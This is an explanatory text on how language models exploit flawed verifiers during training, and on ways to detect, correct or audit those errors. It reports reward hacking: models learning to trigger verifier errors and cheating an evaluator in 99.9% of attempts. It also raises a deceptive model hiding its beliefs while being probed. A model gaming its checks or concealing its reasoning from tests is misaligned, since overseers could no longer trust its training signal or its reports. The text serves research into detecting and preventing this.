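Sampling a small number of programs before training can identify weak test suites. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task, and the number of suspect programs among them predicted well how many such programs the task's tests would later reward (rank correlation 0.80). According to *Checking the Checkers*, repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of these false positives.

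Repairs can introduce new errors, as the defective tests written by language models did, or leave old ones in place. In one study, fine-tuning judging models on the short strings that fooled them cut the average number of false positives in training from 655 to 42. But a new search found other strings that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. It is therefore worth relabelling the pool and comparing the conflict rates again after each repair.

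People can find and fix a misstated formal theorem by testing the statement separately from its proof. If the statement and its negation are both provable, or if the statement has an absurd consequence, something is wrong with the translation into formal language or with the checker. Using several independently written proof checkers protects against software flaws but not against a mistranslation, because they all check the same formal statement.

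### Correct for known error rates

If we can't repair the verifier but know how often it errs, we can adjust its labels. Cai and colleagues developed two such corrections for reinforcement learning. With α and β again standing for the false positive and false negative rates, the *backward correction* replaces the verifier's label v, which is 1 or 0, with

(v − α) / (1 − α − β).

With α = 10% and β = 20%, the corrected reward is 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 for an acceptance and −0.1/0.7 = −0.14 for a rejection. The verifier accepts 80% of right answers, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so their average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The correction therefore restores the true reward on average, but individual rewards vary more, especially when 1 − α − β is small.

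The *forward correction* needs only β. It gives each accepted answer a weight of β and each rejected one a weight of β − 1. Right answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong answers an average weight of −(1 − α − β), so training pushes the model away from wrong answers. To estimate β during training, Cai and colleagues sent a random sample of the rejected answers to a small judging model. If the sample contains a tenth of the rejected answers and the judge overturns 30, about 300 rejected answers in total were probably right.

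In tests with a real rule-based checker, this raised the average score of four models by between 1.4 and 2.4 points. Cai and colleagues also tried errors that depended on an answer's format, with a false negative rate of 5% for some formats and 45% for others. One model scored 17.6 without a correction and 31 to 32 with either one, so the corrections can still help when errors are somewhat systematic.

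Neither correction can be relied on to handle errors that favour a candidate, because both assume that every right answer is equally likely to be rejected and every wrong one equally likely to be accepted. Cai and colleagues show that when errors also depend on something like style, a bias remains, and its size depends on how strongly the errors are related to the direction in which each answer pushes the model. In Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong answer keys, the correction did not reliably help.

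In the example, suppose f tracks truth, so that 520 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and the checker accepts 26 of them. The checker's true error rates are α = 5% and β = 4%. Before any correction, f trails g by 12 answers, and backward correction with exactly these rates widens the gap to about 13. The rates are correct on average, but α is 65% for the disputed answers.

We can estimate the missing rate with planted items. If we plant off-by-one answers with the same mix of sizes as the disputed ones, the checker will accept about 65% of them. Using α = 65% for the disputed answers puts f ahead by about 40. But this works only because we have already used planted items to identify the property that matters, and once we know that property, we could repair the checker instead.

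### Use a perfect verifier occasionally

A verifier that makes no mistakes may be practical if we run it rarely. Egashira and colleagues tried this in reinforcement learning by alternating their faulty verifiers with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier every 10 steps largely solved the problem in runs where accuracy had levelled off too early. Doing so only slowed the decline with the verifier that had made accuracy collapse, and they had to use the perfect verifier every 2 steps to prevent it.

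In most cases, the model kept triggering the error but learned to answer correctly while doing so. The faulty verifier then accepted nearly every answer and provided almost no training signal, so most of the useful signal came from the perfect verifier.

Moya and colleagues instead used audits to correct each training step. Their method pushes the model away from accepted answers that an audit found wrong and towards those it found right. It succeeds if this push is stronger than the faulty reward's pull towards errors. In their experiments with a language model, the correction reversed a decline in correctness even though they audited only some answers.

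A perfect verifier can help much more with a choice between two finished features, as long as we keep its labels separate from the checker's. Suppose we pool both sets of labels on the disputed answers and count them all equally. Each of the checker's labels favours g by 0.3 on average, and each perfect label favours f by 1, so f comes out ahead only if more than 23% of the labels are perfect. If g copied the checker exactly, more than half would have to be perfect. If we keep the labels separate, one perfect label on a disputed answer is enough to show that g is not exact.

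### Look for evidence that needs no labels

Burns hoped to distinguish the model's beliefs from its representation of human opinion without using labels. On questions too hard for people, a feature for "what a human would say" should give a probability near 50%. If the model can answer the question, a feature for its own belief should give a probability near 0% or 100%. We could therefore test both features on such questions and keep the one whose probabilities are further from 50%.

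One critic replied that people are often confident and wrong, particularly when they believe they have seen all the relevant evidence. In the vault example, anyone watching the doctored footage would be sure that the diamond was safe, and a feature that simulates human opinion would give the same answer with equal confidence. Burns answered that we can choose the questions and should pick ones on which people have no real opinion. The critic accepted that this might work, but worried that a deceptive model might not represent the truth at all while someone was testing it.

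The test also requires questions that the model can answer and people can't. If the model can't answer them either, neither feature should give a confident prediction. A probe's confidence may also be uninformative on unfamiliar questions, because activations can lie far along the probe's direction for reasons unrelated to belief.

The idea doesn't carry over well to a feature that tracks a machine verifier. A test suite passes or fails a program however difficult the task is, and an answer checker compares two numbers however hard they were to calculate. There is no obvious reason why a feature that predicts their verdicts would be less certain on hard questions. It might be unsure when the model can't predict the verdict, but the model may then be unsure of the truth too. Judging models are closer to people, since their verdicts can vary from run to run on questions that are difficult for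 them, but they can also be confidently wrong.

Logical consistency is a better test for some machine verifiers, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. A sum has only one correct value, so a feature that accepts both 54,625 and 54,626 for the same sum cannot be exact. In the example, we give the language model each disputed sum with several neighbouring answers. f should accept at most one of them, while g will accept two or three. Similarly, a truth feature should treat 1/3 and 12/36 alike, while a feature that shares a checker's bias towards simplified fractions will not.

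This check goes further than contrast-consistent search, which compares each statement only with its negation. But it still can't detect a rival feature whose mistakes are consistent with one another, as those from human misconceptions can be. For example, Mallen and colleagues taught their models a rule that accepts a sum only if the first digit of the answer is one too high. Like the truth, this rule accepts exactly one answer per sum.

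Researchers can also search for the unwanted feature directly. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study that used contrasting pairs of sentences to find a direction in a model's activations associated with taking shortcuts. Movement along this direction tracked how much the model was cheating its evaluator, and penalising that movement in training cut cheating in one model from 99.9% of attempts to 24.9%. Researchers have reason to audit a candidate that lies close to such a direction, though a truth feature could also overlap with it.

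### Choose, buy audits or keep both

We can choose a candidate if it wins the audits by the required margin and planted items or a different kind of verifier support the result. The audited items should also be about as hard as the questions we will use the feature on. In the example, f won all ten audits and rejected all 60 planted errors, so we can choose it for sums of this kind despite its lower agreement score.

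A large lead in the original labels is enough to choose between the candidates only if we have good reason to think the verifier's errors don't favour either one. We may have such a reason when a proof checker labels short, carefully translated arithmetic statements, but we don't when a judging model labels persuasive essays.

If the evidence is mixed and more audits are available, whether to buy them depends on the cost of a wrong choice. Suppose the feature will be used to judge 100,000 answers, the candidates disagree on 4% of them, and each mistake costs $1. Choosing the wrong candidate costs up to $4,000, so ten audits at $20 each are worth buying if they reduce the chance of a wrong choice by more than 5 percentage points. When neither candidate tracks truth exactly, a wrong choice costs less because each candidate is right on some of the disputed answers. It also takes more audits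 to find the better one.

If nobody can audit the disputed items, we can keep both candidates and act only where they agree. As long as one of them is exact, every shared verdict is right, even if we don't know which candidate is exact. In the example, this gives a verdict on 960 answers and leaves 40 undecided. If accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, we could reject those 40.

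Keeping more candidates leaves more items undecided. With eight candidates, if each of the seven rivals disagrees with the truth feature on a different 4% of items, all eight agree on only 72%. If no candidate tracks truth perfectly, they can also all be wrong on the same items, but the share of such items can't exceed the best candidate's error rate on the pool.

If we act only where the candidate features agree, the share of questions left unanswered also depends on the kind of question. Two features that disagree on 4% of simple sums might disagree on 40% of the problems that nobody can check, and those may be the problems we needed the feature for.
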